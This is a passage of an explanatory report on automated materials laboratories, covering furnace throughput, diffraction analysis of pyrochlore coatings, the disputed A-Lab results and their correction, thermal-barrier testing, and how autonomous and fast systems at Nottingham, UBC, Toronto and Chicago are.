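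The better checks measure something about the sample or its surroundings. Wang and colleagues monitor the flow of cooling water and weigh each sample after melting. Weighing would suit a precursor solution especially well, because the doses determine how much the finished oxide should weigh. If the mixture should yield 1.00 gram of gadolinium zirconate and the balance shows 0.90 grams, some material has probably spilled, while a reading of 1.10 grams suggests that nitrate or water remains.

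Errors in the furnace are serious because they affect a whole rack of samples. The A-Lab's 2024 figures list 403 heating tasks in box furnaces, about 17 of which failed in a way that the software could not fix and had to leave to human operators. Those failures could have affected up to 136 samples. Recovering the powder, a fiddly step that the robots do one sample at a time, failed in this way about 28 times in 2,818, which could have affected only 28 samples.

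### How many samples a furnace can process

With about 17 hours of heating and holding, over 4 hours of cooling to 300 °C and some time to finish cooling and reload, one A-Lab furnace can complete roughly one NASICON run a day. The easiest way to get more from it is to put more crucibles inside. A rack holds eight, and the laboratory had four box furnaces in 2024. For the 78 samples in the main NASICON campaign, the difference would be large:

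| Arrangement | Furnace time at one run a day |
|---|---:|
| One crucible in one furnace | 78 days |
| Eight crucibles in one furnace | 10 days |
| Eight crucibles in each of four furnaces | 3 days |

Rendy and colleagues chose 16 samples for the second round partly because 16 is a multiple of eight. A faster arm would make almost no difference to any of these times. Even doubling the loading time from five minutes to ten would add less than 1 per cent to a daily run.

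Racks are hard to fill, though, because every sample in a furnace gets the same heating schedule. The A-Lab's 2024 figures show 2,818 powder recoveries for 505 heating runs, which suggests five or six samples per run. Those runs include some in smaller tube furnaces and some in furnaces that people operated by hand. Over its first year and a half under AlabOS, the laboratory made about 3,500 samples, or between six and seven a day, although its four box furnaces alone could in principle have handled 32 a day.

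One solution is to round the temperatures so that more samples can share a run. Walters and colleagues rounded down to the nearest 100 °C, which can leave a sample almost 100 °C below the intended temperature. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), also based on experiments in the A-Lab, describes rounding to the nearest 100 °C, which limits the change to 50 °C. The newer A-Lab system rounds to the nearest 50 °C.

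Even small changes in heating temperature can matter. One of the newer system's lithium chlorides, containing manganese and scandium, conducted ions poorly after heating at 450 °C, apparently because the ingredients had not fully reacted. A slightly different mixture heated at up to 550 °C conducted about three times as well. Some of the gain may have come from the change in composition, but researchers who heated samples only at 450 °C could have dismissed the whole family of materials.

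Shortening the hold is another option. Walters and colleagues used the same heating rates as the NASICON study but held the top temperature for only one hour, because they wanted to catch reactions at an early stage. For a run at 1,100 °C, this cuts the time before cooling from 17 hours to 6. A one-hour hold might also suit Nottingham's solution-based samples. If so, two runs a day would be realistic in a furnace that cools like the A-Lab's.

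Batches also give active learning fewer chances to learn from results, since the algorithm has to choose every sample in the rack before results are available for any of them. If heating takes a day, 40 experiments done singly would take 40 days and give the model 39 chances to use a new result in choosing the next sample. In racks of eight, they would take five days and give it four. McDannald and colleagues leave the best batch size as an open problem, and it may change during a search. When heating takes this long, a full rack will usually be the better choice, provided that the algorithm makes the eight compositions sufficiently different.

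### Two arms in a glovebox

The system that Fei and colleagues described in 2026, which has two robotic arms and two box furnaces, is the A-Lab's closest match to Nottingham's hardware. It stands in a sealed, nitrogen-filled glovebox because the lithium chlorides it makes react with traces of water in the air. A rail carries samples between the arms, so neither has to enter the other's working space. To save room, the team stacked equipment vertically and put the arms and furnaces, which need little attention, in the middle, where they are hard to reach through the gloves.

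Each furnace takes a rack of six crucibles. If t is the length of a cycle in hours, N is the number of furnaces and B is the number of crucibles in each, the greatest possible output is

samples per day = 24NB/t

Two furnaces, each holding six crucibles and running a 21-hour cycle, can process 13.7 samples a day. For each sample, dispensing takes 19 minutes, mixing takes 20, and grinding and preparing the powder for X-ray diffraction takes 37. Even if the machines did these steps one after another, 12 samples would need about 15 hours, so the furnaces are the bottleneck. With a third furnace, the 18 samples in each 21-hour cycle would need almost 23 hours of other work, and the laboratory would have to overlap those steps to keep its furnaces busy.

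In practice the system made 352 samples in 53 days, or 6.6 a day, just under half the maximum. Partly empty racks and the measurements that followed could each explain part of the gap. People sealed each powder under a film, carried it to the diffractometer outside the glovebox and loaded another portion into a press to measure its conductivity.

Researchers designed 89 of the samples, including the first 77, and AI agents based on GPT-5 proposed the other 263. The goal was a compound that conducted lithium ions reasonably well and consisted mainly of the intended crystal structure, called spinel. One of the agents' first 75 samples met both conditions, compared with four of their last 75. Fei and colleagues present this as a fourfold improvement, but with such small counts the difference could easily be due to chance. The stronger result is that the same two arms and two furnaces could process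 mixtures of 19 metals for almost eight weeks, though people still did part of the work after each run.

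## Testing the product, from furnace sample to working coating

According to AZoRobotics, the sequence that the Nottingham team demonstrated ends when the system retrieves the processed sample. Further tests are needed to show whether the sample is a pyrochlore, how well it conducts heat and whether it would stay on a turbine blade. X-ray diffraction can usually identify the crystal within an hour, but testing how long a coating lasts can take weeks, so a laboratory has to decide which tests to include in its automated cycle.

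### Pyrochlore or fluorite?

Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which follow from Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the spacing between the layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The instrument sweeps through a range of angles and records a peak at each angle where the law holds for some spacing in the crystal. Powder suits this method because its grains point in every direction, so one sweep covers all the spacings.

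Pyrochlore and defect fluorite share their strongest peaks because their atoms sit in nearly the same places. But the pattern of metals in a pyrochlore repeats over twice the distance, and the longer repeat adds some weak peaks. For gadolinium zirconate, with a repeat of about 1.05 nanometres and the usual copper X-ray source, the main ones are:

| Layer spacing (nm) | Angle, 2θ | Structure with this peak |
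|---:|---:|---|
| 0.607 | 14.6° | Pyrochlore only |
| 0.317 | 28.1° | Pyrochlore only |
| 0.304 | 29.4° | Both (strongest peak) |
| 0.241 | 37.2° | Pyrochlore only |
| 0.202 | 44.7° | Pyrochlore only |

The extra peaks are weak because the X-rays scattered by the two metals partly cancel at those angles, while at 29.4° they add up. If only the metals mattered, the intensity of an extra peak relative to the strongest one would be roughly

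(N₁ − N₂)² / 4(N₁ + N₂)²

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of electrons in the two ions. Gadolinium has 61 and zirconium 36, which gives just under 2 per cent. The oxygen atoms and the angle of measurement also matter, and can raise the figure to several per cent.

A quick scan can easily miss a peak of that size. Suppose the strongest peak contains 1,000 counts and an extra peak contains 20, on a background of 50. The background varies randomly by about 7 counts, so the extra peak is barely visible. A scan ten times as long would give the extra peak 200 counts against a variation of about 22, making it clearly visible. If the extra peaks are missing, the sample may be defect fluorite or a pyrochlore that was scanned too briefly.

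Monoclinic zirconia, which might remain if the ingredients did not fully react, has a strong peak near 28.2° that can be mistaken for the pyrochlore peak at 28.1°. It also has a peak near 31.5°, where pyrochlore has none, so a careful analyst checks there as well. Raman spectroscopy, which measures how a crystal's vibrations change the colour of laser light, provides another check because it is highly sensitive to how the oxygen atoms are arranged.

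Most laboratories use Rietveld refinement to analyse a whole pattern. A program calculates the pattern that a proposed crystal would produce, then adjusts the crystal's dimensions, the positions of its atoms and the shape of the peaks until the calculation matches the measurement as closely as possible. If the model includes several crystals, the program also estimates how much of each the sample contains.

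The result depends on which crystals the program tries. If the model contains only a pyrochlore, the program will return the best-fitting pyrochlore, whatever the sample contains. Peaks that the expected crystal doesn't produce are a persistent bottleneck, according to *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026). Someone normally has to search a library for the missing crystal, which interrupts an otherwise automatic process.

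### The A-Lab and its 41 materials

The best-known dispute over an automated laboratory concerned this kind of analysis. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, Nature, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days. The targets came from databases of crystals whose stability the Materials Project and Google DeepMind had calculated. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. If none gave a product that was more than half target by weight, an active-learning algorithm suggested others.

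The robots tried 355 recipes, and 37 per cent of them produced their target. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of the 41 targets that the robots made. Active learning improved the yield for nine targets, including six that had not formed at first.

Software also analyzed the results. Machine-learning models matched each diffraction pattern to a set of crystals, and automated Rietveld refinement checked the match. Because the team knew of no measured patterns for the targets, the software used patterns simulated from the calculated structures, in which each metal had its own fixed positions.

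Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised objections on X, and then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University for a fuller analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They discussed 43 products, because people had obtained two more by regrinding and reheating samples. In seven of these, the target made up less than half the product. Of the other 36, they found at least one serious problem in 35:

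| Problem | Samples affected |
|---|---:|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement too poorly to be trusted | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the metals are in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound is the intended one, but a database already listed it | 3 |

The most common problem is easiest to see in Mg₃NiO₄, a magnesium nickel oxide and one of the two compounds that needed human help. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and mix in any proportion, with the two metals scattered at random. Chemists have studied these mixtures for years. In the predicted compound, the metals were instead arranged regularly, which would have produced an extra peak near 21°, but the measured pattern didn't have one.

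The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits a random mixture. It measures 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre) and 4.172 in nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample, at 4.203, is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as it should be if a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. The laboratory had made the right composition, but the material was almost certainly already known.

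Five of the disputed compounds were pyrochlores containing lead and antimony. In each, another metal, such as tin or zirconium, shared the antimony positions, and the prediction put the two elements in a fixed order. Other chemists had made disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. Ordered and disordered versions of the tin compound give nearly the same X-ray pattern, because tin and antymony ions have 46 electrons each. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with the known disordered pyrochlore and some tin oxide. They make the same point about the hafnium compound, but it is weaker there because a hafnium atom has 21 more electrons than an antimony atom.

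Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs without the instrument settings, and they acknowledge that others could improve on their fits. Some of their alternative identifications may therefore be wrong. But their argument about ordering doesn't depend on a perfect fit, because a pattern that fits a known material and a new one equally well is not evidence for the new one.

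Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had answered Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided further data supporting the results and wrote that "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". Ceder said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without such help. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* adds that the new evidence supported the claim that the compounds contained the right ingredients. This answered the criticisms only partially at best, since the ordered and disordered versions of a compound contain the same ingredients.

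In January 2026 it emerged that Nature had corrected the paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They rechecked the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. For the other four, X-ray diffraction alone could not establish whether the target was present. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers checked the new analysis. If the dropped compound is also removed from the list of targets, the success rate falls from 71 to 63 per cent.

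The original paper supports the authors' explanation only in part. It defined the targets as new to the laboratory, meaning they were absent from the training data. But it also stated that, to the authors' knowledge, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58, and its title included the phrase "novel materials". The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

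The correction therefore still counts most of the A-Lab's syntheses as successes but withdraws the claim of discovery. Its 36 confirmed successes are hard to reconcile with Leeman and colleagues' finding of problems in 35 of 36 samples. Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as success, since a sample with the right composition but the wrong ordering could be classed either way.

### How to check an automated result

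The A-Lab's trouble came mainly from its software, which looked for the target without giving enough weight to known materials that could produce the same pattern. A more accurate dispenser or a better furnace would have made no difference. The problem also occurs outside the A-Lab. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt examined a tantalum chromium oxide that Microsoft's generative AI model, MatterGen, had proposed as new. The sample that chemists made from this proposal was disordered, and Juelsholt identified it as a known compound.

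Better software can test more of the alternatives. *Dara* (2025), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes a program that searches all plausible combinations of crystals for a given set of elements and runs a refinement on each. When several combinations fit, the program reports all of them, and choosing between them takes a specialist or another instrument. This is slower than accepting the best match, but it records the uncertainty. The program would still miss a disordered compound if its library held only ordered ones.

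Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the dispute, told Chemistry World that AI systems would have to learn that metals can share positions. Until then, Latturner said, "a knowledgeable human is needed to analyse the data". Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, nevertheless described the A-Lab as "human-free" several months after news of a correction that people had to reread the patterns to make.

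Novelty matters less for Nottingham. A mixed rare-earth zirconate doesn't have to be new to science to be a good coating, and the chemist wants a random mixture of rare earths because the irregularities scatter heat. But if the software labelled a defect fluorite as a pyrochlore, the model guiding the search would learn the wrong boundary between the two and apply it to every later candidate. Saving the raw patterns along with the software's labels would let a chemist correct such an error afterwards.

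### Measuring thermal conductivity

Once the crystal is right, the laboratory has to find out how well it conducts heat. It is difficult to drive a steady, known flow of heat through a small disc at 1,000 °C, so most laboratories measure how quickly a change in temperature spreads and calculate the conductivity from that:

k = αρc

The thermal diffusivity, α, describes the speed of spreading, ρ is the density and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. For a ceramic with α = 0.5 mm²/s, ρ = 6,500 kg/m³ and c = 450 J/kg·K,

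k = 0.0000005 × 6,500 × 450 = 1.46 W/m·K

The usual way to measure α is the laser flash method. A short pulse heats one face of the disc, and an infrared detector records the temperature of the other. If no heat escapes, then

α = 0.139L²/t

where L is the thickness and t is the time the far face takes to reach half its final temperature rise. A disc of this ceramic 1 mm thick would take 0.28 seconds. Technicians normally spray both faces with graphite, because many oxides let some of the laser light straight through.

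The flash measurement is quick, but preparing the disc takes work. A disc 12.7 mm across and 1 mm thick weighs about 0.8 grams, so it uses most of a one-gram batch. Somebody has to grind the furnace product, press it into shape and fire it again, often at a higher temperature, to close the pores. A robot could do these steps, but each would need its own checks, and a disc that cracked in the press could not be used to measure conductivity.

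Suppose the diffusivity and heat capacity are each uncertain by 3 per cent and the density by 1 per cent. If the errors are independent, the conductivity is uncertain by √(3² + 3² + 1²), or 4.4 per cent, which is 0.06 W/m·K in this example. A second ceramic measured at 1.40 W/m·K would then be indistinguishable from the one at 1.46.

The heat capacity needs care because laboratories often calculate it instead of measuring it. For gadolinium zirconate, the theoretical high-temperature limit is 451 J/kg·K, so 450 is reasonable for a hot coating. The value is lower at room temperature, so using 450 would make the ceramic look like a worse insulator than it is.

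Pores cause larger errors. Fully dense gadolinium zirconate weighs about 6,950 kg/m³, so a sample at 6,500 is 6.5 per cent empty space. For a small amount of rounded pores, a common approximation is

k = k₀(1 − 4φ/3)

where k₀ is the conductivity of the solid ceramic and φ is the fraction of pores. The solid in the example would have a conductivity of 1.60 W/m·K. The same material would give very different readings in samples of different quality:

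| Porosity | Measured conductivity (W/m·K) |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.60 |
| 5% | 1.49 |
| 10% | 1.39 |
| 15% | 1.28 |

An algorithm that searches for low conductivity would favour compositions that are hard to densify, because the pores left after firing would lower their measured conductivity. Correcting every value to zero porosity removes most of this bias, if the laboratory measures each disc's density. The correction fails for flat cracks, because cracks lying across the direction of heat flow block much more heat than round pores of the same volume.

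### From a good powder to a coating

A coating needs pores that differ in form from those in a badly fired disc, and the deposition method determines that form. In plasma spraying, droplets of molten ceramic hit the surface at high speed, flatten to a few micrometres thick and solidify almost at once. Thousands of these flattened droplets pile up with gaps between them. Many of the gaps lie parallel to the surface, across the flow of heat, so the coating insulates better than its porosity alone would suggest.

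Spraying can also change the material. The droplets get much hotter than a furnace sample, hot enough for rare-earth oxides to evaporate from a zirconate faster than zirconium oxide does, so the coating's composition can differ from the sample's. The droplets also freeze so quickly that the coating can form as defect fluorite even if the furnace sample was a pyrochlore, and then change slowly in service.

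Vapour deposition gives the same ceramic a different structure. An electron beam evaporates a solid block, and the vapour condenses on the blade as narrow columns. The columns can move apart slightly when the metal expands, which helps the coating survive repeated heating. But the gaps between them run in the direction the heat flows, so they block less of it. Metals that evaporate at different rates are a problem here too, because the first part of the layer to form can differ in composition from the last.

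The two coatings also attach differently. A sprayed coating interlocks mechanically with a roughened bond coat, while vapour-deposited columns grow from the thin alumina layer on a smooth one. Tests on a powder sample cannot measure either kind of attachment. For these reasons, two ceramics may rank differently after spraying than they did as powders, especially when their conductivities differ by only a few per cent.

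### Heat cycles, grit and molten glass

The main durability test heats and cools a coated metal coupon until the ceramic comes off. Cooling is the dangerous part, because the metal shrinks more than the ceramic. If the coating stays flat and nothing relieves the strain, the energy stored in each square metre is

U = E(ΔαΔT)²h/(1 − ν)

where E is the coating's stiffness, Δα the difference in thermal expansion, ΔT the fall in temperature, h the thickness and ν Poisson's ratio. Take a porous coating 0.2 mm thick with a stiffness of 40 gigapascals, on a superalloy that expands by 6 millionths per kelvin more than the ceramic. Cooling by 1,000 K would store about 360 joules per square metre. Small cracks relieve some of the strain in practice. If sintering doubled the stiffness, the stored energy would double, and a spreading crack would have twice as much to draw on.

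This test is slow because a coating that lasts 1,000 one-hour cycles takes six weeks to fail. Testing several coupons in one furnace gives more results, but the first result comes no sooner. Lifetimes also vary among coatings from the same batch, so a single coupon is weak evidence. A plain furnace heats the whole coupon evenly, while a more realistic rig heats the ceramic with a flame and cools the metal behind it with air.

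Erosion tests are quicker. A technician blasts the coating with a known mass of grit at a fixed speed and angle, then weighs the coupon to measure the ceramic lost. The usual CMAS test is to spread the powdered glass on the coating, heat it, cut the coupon open and measure how far the melt has soaked in. Both tests destroy the sample. They could also reverse the ranking from the conductivity test, because extra pores improve insulation but make the ceramic easier to erode and infiltrate.

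### Ada, a laboratory that sprays its own coatings

The University of British Columbia's Ada showed several years ago, using thin films of palladium, that an automated laboratory can include deposition in its loop. The property studied was electrical conductivity, but moving from a small sample to a sprayed layer poses a similar problem.

In *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*, MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2022) began with a simpler method. Ada placed drops of precursor solution on glass slides, heated them and measured the resulting films, about two an hour. It could run 40 to 60 experiments before somebody had to restock it, and completed 253 in all. The team then sprayed three of the best recipes onto hot glass. At 191 °C the films reached 0.11 million siemens per metre, about 1 per cent of the conductivity of solid palladium. At 226 °C they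 reached 2.0 million, comparable with the low end of the range for films made by sputtering, a vacuum process.

Films made from drops had improved with temperature up to 280 °C, but when the group sprayed the same precursors at 250 °C, they failed to form a continuous film. In *A Self-driving Laboratory Optimizes A Scalable Process For Making Functional Coatings*, Rupnow, MacLeod and colleagues therefore let the algorithm control seven spraying variables, including temperature, nozzle height, air flow and the composition of the liquid.

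Ada ran 91 cycles, normally making two films in each. In every cycle it mixed the liquid, sprayed it, measured the film's thickness with X-rays and its electrical conductance with a four-point probe, and chose the next conditions. The first 15 sets of conditions were random. Up to four samples were in progress at once, so the algorithm often had to choose new conditions before the last three results were in. To keep the algorithm from choosing the same conditions repeatedly, the team made it alternate between cautious and exploratory rules, with every fourth choice as far as possible from anything already tested.

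The best conditions came in the 63rd cycle and gave a conductivity of 4.08 million siemens per metre, twice the previous record for this method. The liquid contained 30 per cent of a solvent that boils at 189 °C instead of 82 °C, and a strong flow of air briefly cooled the glass. Both make physical sense, because a droplet on a very hot surface can float on its own vapour and never stick.

Part of the gain came simply from thicker films, which conducted better because isolated islands of palladium joined up. The algorithm favoured a concentrated liquid and the lowest nozzle height the team had allowed, both of which put more palladium on the glass. It therefore improved its score partly through the structure of the sample, as a search that rewards porous ceramics does. This was useful here because the researchers wanted a conductive film, however it was achieved.

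The group then sprayed an area eight times as large with the same recipe, changing only the nozzle's path and the amount of liquid. The large film's conductivity was 4.59 ± 0.49 million siemens per metre, compared with 4.31 ± 0.86 for the small one. Conductivity therefore held up at the larger size, though the difference is too small to count as an improvement.

A thermal barrier would be much harder. Ada's films were 10 to 100 nanometres thick, so a 0.2 mm coating would be at least 2,000 times thicker. Ada sprayed onto glass at around 260 °C, without plasma, and its films did not have to survive heating cycles or grit. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Ada* gives the example of a corrosion-resistant coating that works on a small metal coupon but cracks or peels on a large vehicle. Electrical conductivity is also a convenient target because a probe can measure it quickly on the finished film.

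UChicago PME's *Self-driving lab learns to grow materials on its own* describes a University of Chicago system that makes thin metal films by vapour deposition, also for electronics, and chooses what to try next. Nottingham's earlier plan for closed-loop plasma spraying, which was not part of the 2026 demonstration, was closer to what an engine needs than either of these systems.

### Faster tests for thermal barriers

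Industry is also trying to evaluate thermal barriers faster. In May 2025, researchers from Oerlikon Metco, which supplies coating materials and spraying equipment, presented an approach that combines thermodynamic modelling and AI with high-throughput experiments that refine the models. *Data-Driven Design and Rapid Evaluation of Novel Thermal Barrier Coatings* (Kaufmann, Sharobem and colleagues, 2025) argues that human intuition alone is not enough, because a coating has to meet so many demands at once and there are so many possible mixtures.

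Their summary of the talk contains no test results, so it is hard to judge how much time the method saves. They say that two of the most widely used materials, yttria-stabilised zirconia and gadolinium zirconate, date from the 1980s and the early 2000s, and that few of the many other candidates researchers have evaluated since have reached the market. This suggests that the later tests eliminate most candidates.

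A laboratory could run X-ray diffraction on every sample, measure conductivity and density on those with the right crystal structure, and spray only the best few. Heating cycles would run separately for weeks, with results added to the model as they arrived. The quick tests might reject a ceramic with ordinary conductivity but exceptional durability, so it would be worth occasionally spraying a lower-ranked candidate.

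The University of Manchester and Rolls-Royce have a related project on environmental barrier coatings, which protect ceramic composite parts in hotter engines. Digital Materials CDT's *High-throughput making, characterising and testing of environmental barrier coatings for data-centric innovation* describes doctoral research that will use AI to speed up their development. Judging by its title, the project will cover both making and testing the coatings, but it is still a plan and has not yet led to a published coating.

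## How autonomous and how fast the laboratory is

King proposes six levels of laboratory autonomy, numbered 0 to 5, based on how much people have to intervene. At level 1, a system performs a single scientific task, such as analysing data. At level 2, it integrates several tasks into a workflow. At level 3, it runs a closed loop, but people set the question and the range of experiments.

The levels do not measure quality. A level 3 laboratory could run for months without help and find nothing useful. King wants researchers to report reliability and scientific importance separately.

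### What Nottingham has automated

The table below shows who or what performs each function of the Nottingham laboratory, which is the question underlying the scale. It relies on AZoRobotics's reprint of the university's text. "Shown" means that the university describes a demonstration, and "claimed" means that it reports a result without explaining how the laboratory produced it.

| Function | Status | What the university announced |
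|---|---|---|
| Choosing compositions | Claimed | Researchers used active learning to identify several pyrochlores |
| Preparing samples | Shown | The system dispensed different liquids accurately and mixed a precursor solution |
| Heating and cooling | Shown | It moved the material for furnace processing, managed the cooling and retrieved the sample |
| Measuring | Not stated | Nothing about automated tests of structure or thermal conductivity |
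| Interpreting results | Not stated | Nothing about who or what turned measurements into data for the model |
| Recovering from errors | Not stated | Nothing about what happens when a step fails |

An algorithm that only chooses compositions would be at level 1. The link between mixing and heating supports a reasonable case for level 2. Nothing in the announcement supports level 3, but it is still possible, because a short text can easily leave out an instrument the team uses every day.

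The last row matters because a laboratory that stops at every fault still needs somebody nearby. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) lists recovery, feedback, constraints and the authority to act among the things a system must demonstrate to be called autonomous.

Hussain's remark that the work creates opportunities for "further integration" with intelligent planning is weak evidence that the loop was still open. It would be an odd thing to emphasise if the algorithm already received every result and sent the next recipe to the robots. But "further" implies that some integration already exists, and a team with a working loop might still want a better planner. Hussain was also speaking to a general audience.

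A level number means different things on different scales. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, use five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars and place the A-Lab in Berkeley at level 4. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which is mainly about large shared research facilities, places the A-Lab at level 5, the highest level on its scale. King's description of level 3 also fits the A-Lab.

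### Is it self-driving?

The case for calling the platform self-driving is that active learning guides it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes robotic laboratories, which automate operations that people have fixed in advance, from self-driving ones, which use observations to choose later experiments. It reserves the term "dark laboratory" for systems meant to run for long periods and handle their own faults. Under these definitions, a laboratory can be self-driving even if people carry some of the materials.

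Researchers use the term this way. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes a system that grows thin films by sputtering, in which fast ions knock atoms off a solid target and the atoms settle on a surface. After each run, a person carries the film to an optical instrument. Software then analyses the film's spectrum, changes the growth settings and starts the next run.

*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* uses a much stricter definition, equating "self-driving laboratory" with full autonomy, in which the system also forms the hypothesis. Few laboratories that use the name would qualify. A more practical but still strict rule is that results must return to the algorithm without a person in between. The sputtering system comes close to meeting this rule, since a person moves the film but does not handle the data.

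The university has not described this kind of feedback at Nottingham. The looser name is fair if the robots made the pyrochlores and the measurements guided the choice of what to make next, even if a technician carried each sample across the room. If people made the pyrochlores in a separate furnace, the robots and the algorithm have so far been two different projects.

### Measures of speed and reliability

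The university has not published any figures for the laboratory's speed. These measures would allow a comparison with other laboratories:

| Measure | Definition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Usable samples completed per day | Days or weeks of normal operation |
| Unattended running time | How long the system works before it needs a person | A log of many runs, including those that stopped |
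| Success rate | Share of attempts that give a usable sample | A count of every attempt |
| Repeatability | Spread among samples made with identical settings | Repeats of the same composition |
| Acceleration | Time or experiments that a stated baseline needs, divided by the laboratory's own | The same target pursued both ways |

One completed sequence provides almost none of this evidence. It shows how long one sample takes, but throughput also depends on how many crucibles share the furnace and whether the arms can prepare the next batch while the furnace is hot. Measuring repeatability requires at least two samples.

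A single successful run is also weak evidence of the success rate. A system that fails 19 times in 20 still has a 5 per cent chance of completing its first run. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of runs succeed, a team would need 29 successes in a row.

Even a good success rate can mean frequent interruptions. If 95 per cent of samples go through without a fault, and any fault stops the machines, the chance of completing 20 samples without stopping is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. A laboratory that makes 20 samples a night would need help on about two nights in three.

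Acceleration is the easiest of these measures to exaggerate, because it depends on the baseline. In published comparisons, active learning needs a median of one-sixth as many experiments as random choice. If the laboratory matched that median and its robots doubled the number of experiments completed each day, it would be 12 times as fast as people who choose experiments at random and work by hand, but only twice as fast as people who work by hand with the same algorithm.

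A robotic laboratory can also be useful without being faster, because it can free a researcher from several hours of dispensing and loading. Most of the time needed for a ceramic sample is furnace time, which robots do not shorten.

### Toronto's alloys

The University of Toronto's search for heat-resistant alloys is a useful comparison because those alloys were also meant for jet engines. The team printed mixtures of nickel, cobalt and chromium by laser-directed energy deposition, in which a laser melts metal powder as a machine feeds it onto a surface.

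Gaulin reports in *AI-Driven Lab Discovers 3D-Printable Alloys for Extreme Heat* that the model started with data on 27 alloys, each described by 21 properties. Six rounds of choosing, printing and testing alloys followed. Some rounds favoured alloys likely to print well, and others took more risk in the search for hardness. When one alloy cracked during printing, the team gave the result to the model, which moved its search to compositions that were easier to print.

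The team also tested 90 combinations of laser power, scanning speed and powder feed rate before it compared alloys. This was sensible because poor settings could leave a good composition full of holes.

The search found six printable alloys, about 40 per cent harder at room temperature than an equal mixture of the three metals. Two did well in hotter tests:

| Nickel / cobalt / chromium (%) | Test | Result compared with Inconel 625 |
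|---|---|---|
| 12 / 62 / 26 | Hardness at 600 °C | 4.4% harder |
| 36 / 14 / 50 | Oxidation at 1,000 °C | 84.6% less mass gained |

Inconel 625 is an established nickel-based alloy. The oxidation result is more impressive than the hardness result, because a 4.4 per cent difference in hardness could be within the test's error, which Gaulin does not give. The team did not test ductility or fatigue life, so an alloy that does well in these tests could still crack in an engine.

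The University of Toronto describes "minimal human intervention" and robot-assisted manufacturing, but does not list the steps that people performed. People chose the metals and the properties to improve, but neither account says who removed the printed samples, prepared them for testing or entered the results.

Toronto's account explains how results, including failures, changed the next choice, but gives little detail about what the machines did between tests. Nottingham's account describes the machines but gives little detail about the feedback.

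The laboratory's speed is also uncertain, because the university says the work took "just a few weeks" but does not say how long the same search would take by other means. Only two proportions can vary independently in a mixture of three metals, so 27 starting alloys cover the range of possible mixtures far better than they would for 17 rare earths.

### Chicago's silver films

The University of Chicago's thin-film system has a much better documented loop. *A Machine Learning Approach Capturing Hidden Parameters in Autonomous Thin-Film Deposition* (Zheng, Blake and colleagues, 2024) describes a vacuum chamber in which silver evaporates and condenses on glass. The chamber has a robotic holder with 72 places, and lasers of five colours measure each film as it grows. A Gaussian process model uses the readings to choose the temperature of the silver source and the growth time.

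The task was to make films that reflected a requested share of the light the silver did not absorb. A film counted as a success if that share came within 0.025 of the target on a scale from 0 to 1.

The team first grew 24 films with identical settings. At one laser colour, the share of light the films reflected had a standard deviation of 0.061, more than twice the permitted error. The likely causes were small differences in the glass and in the gas left in the chamber, which the team could not measure directly. If the scatter followed a bell curve centred on the target, only about 32 per cent of films would succeed even with perfect settings, so a success would take about three attempts on average.

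To solve this, the laboratory began each film with a thin calibration layer. The layer's reflectance showed how silver was growing on that piece of glass, and the model adjusted the rest of the recipe accordingly. Accounting for this reading cut the unexplained scatter to 0.032. By the same rough calculation, 57 per cent of films would then succeed, so a successful film would take an average of 1.8 attempts.

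The results were close to these estimates. The system reached five targets in an average of two attempts each when it had the calibration layer and a model that had chosen some of its own training films, compared with an average of 3.6 when it had neither. Zheng and colleagues changed both at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, but the calculation suggests that the calibration layer could account for most of the gain.

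This is a real baseline, and it gives an acceleration factor of 1.8. With the 17 training films that each version needed, the full system used 27 films for the five targets and the simpler one used 35, which lowers the factor to 1.3. Training films remain useful for later targets, so the factor would rise towards 1.8 as the system took on more targets.

UChicago PME, the university's engineering school, gives the average as 2.3 attempts per target, including two harder targets that specified the reflection at two colours. The system also abandoned five films while pursuing those targets because their calibration layers showed that it could not reach the goal on that glass. Zheng and colleagues do not count these films as attempts, but including them raises the average to three pieces of glass per target.

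The machine processed 38 samples without human intervention during training and testing. It can take up to 72 in succession, but the team does not report a run of that length. Each training film took from a little over an hour to more than six hours to grow, according to the formula the team used to set growth times.

People were more involved before the experiments began. A group of mostly undergraduates built the system for less than $100,000, according to UChicago PME. People also set the temperature range, the targets and the permitted error, and presumably loaded the glass and silver. After that, the system could determine without human help when a film was good enough because it measured every film where it grew, which isn't possible with a ceramic in a closed furnace.

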